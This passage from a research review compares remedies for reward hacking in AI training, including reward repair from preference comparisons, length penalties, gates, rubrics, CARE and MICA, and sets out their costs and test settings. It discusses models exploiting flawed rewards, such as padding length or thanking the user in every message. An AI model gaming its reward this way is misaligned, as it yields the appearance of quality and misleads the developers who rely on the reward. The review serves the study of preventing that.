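Here L_pref measures how badly the repaired reward predicts the comparisons, τ₁ and τ₂ are the two behaviors in a pair, and τ⁺ is the preferred one. The second term discourages changes where the original reward was already right. The third discourages raising the score of the preferred behavior. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink over time, so the correction can eventually take any form needed to fit the comparisons.

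Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated control tasks, which were setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin, directing traffic and watering tomatoes. They did not test it on language. With the same number of comparisons, the repaired reward matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch. However, a program generated the comparisons from the true reward, with some random noise, so they contained no human mistakes or biases. In the insulin task, training on the final repaired reward for longer than usual eventually made the results worse.

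### Costs and test settings

Human judgment is usually the most expensive part of repairing the reward. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid most of their raters a dollar per judgment, so checking one feature on 100 pairs, with three judgments each, cost about $300. At that rate, judging each of CARE's 2,800 pairs three times would cost $8,400. A developer who collects fresh labels might pay a similar amount in every round.

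| Remedy | Main added cost | What the experiments tested |
|---|---|---|
| Separate length score | One more output from the reward model | Single replies, with some human ratings |
| Feature added to losing replies | Rewriting and retraining for each named feature | Reward models' choices between single replies |
| Constrained training | Up to ten extra runs, and a trusted measure of quality | Single next lines in a conversation |
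| Gate | A reliable test of the main quality | Mostly mathematics and programming |
| Fixed rubric | An AI judge for every reply | Single medical and scientific answers |
| CARE | Human comparisons, plus a rubric writer and a judge at every turn | Whole conversations with simulated users; human ratings of single replies |
| MICA | A simulated user and a judge at every turn | Whole conversations with simulated users |
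| Reward repair | New comparisons in every round | Control tasks without language |

An ensemble requires training several reward models and running them all on each reply. The remedies in the table that need the fewest extra resources are the separate length score, which needs no new labels, and a gate with a test that a program can run.

Only CARE and MICA trained agents in multi-turn conversations, and both used simulated users. The other results provide little evidence about habits that become a problem through repetition, such as thanking the user in every message. A gate applied to each reply separately would let all those thanks through if each reply was also helpful. To catch the habit, the reward would have to account for the agent's earlier replies, as Zhan and colleagues' measure of change between turns did.
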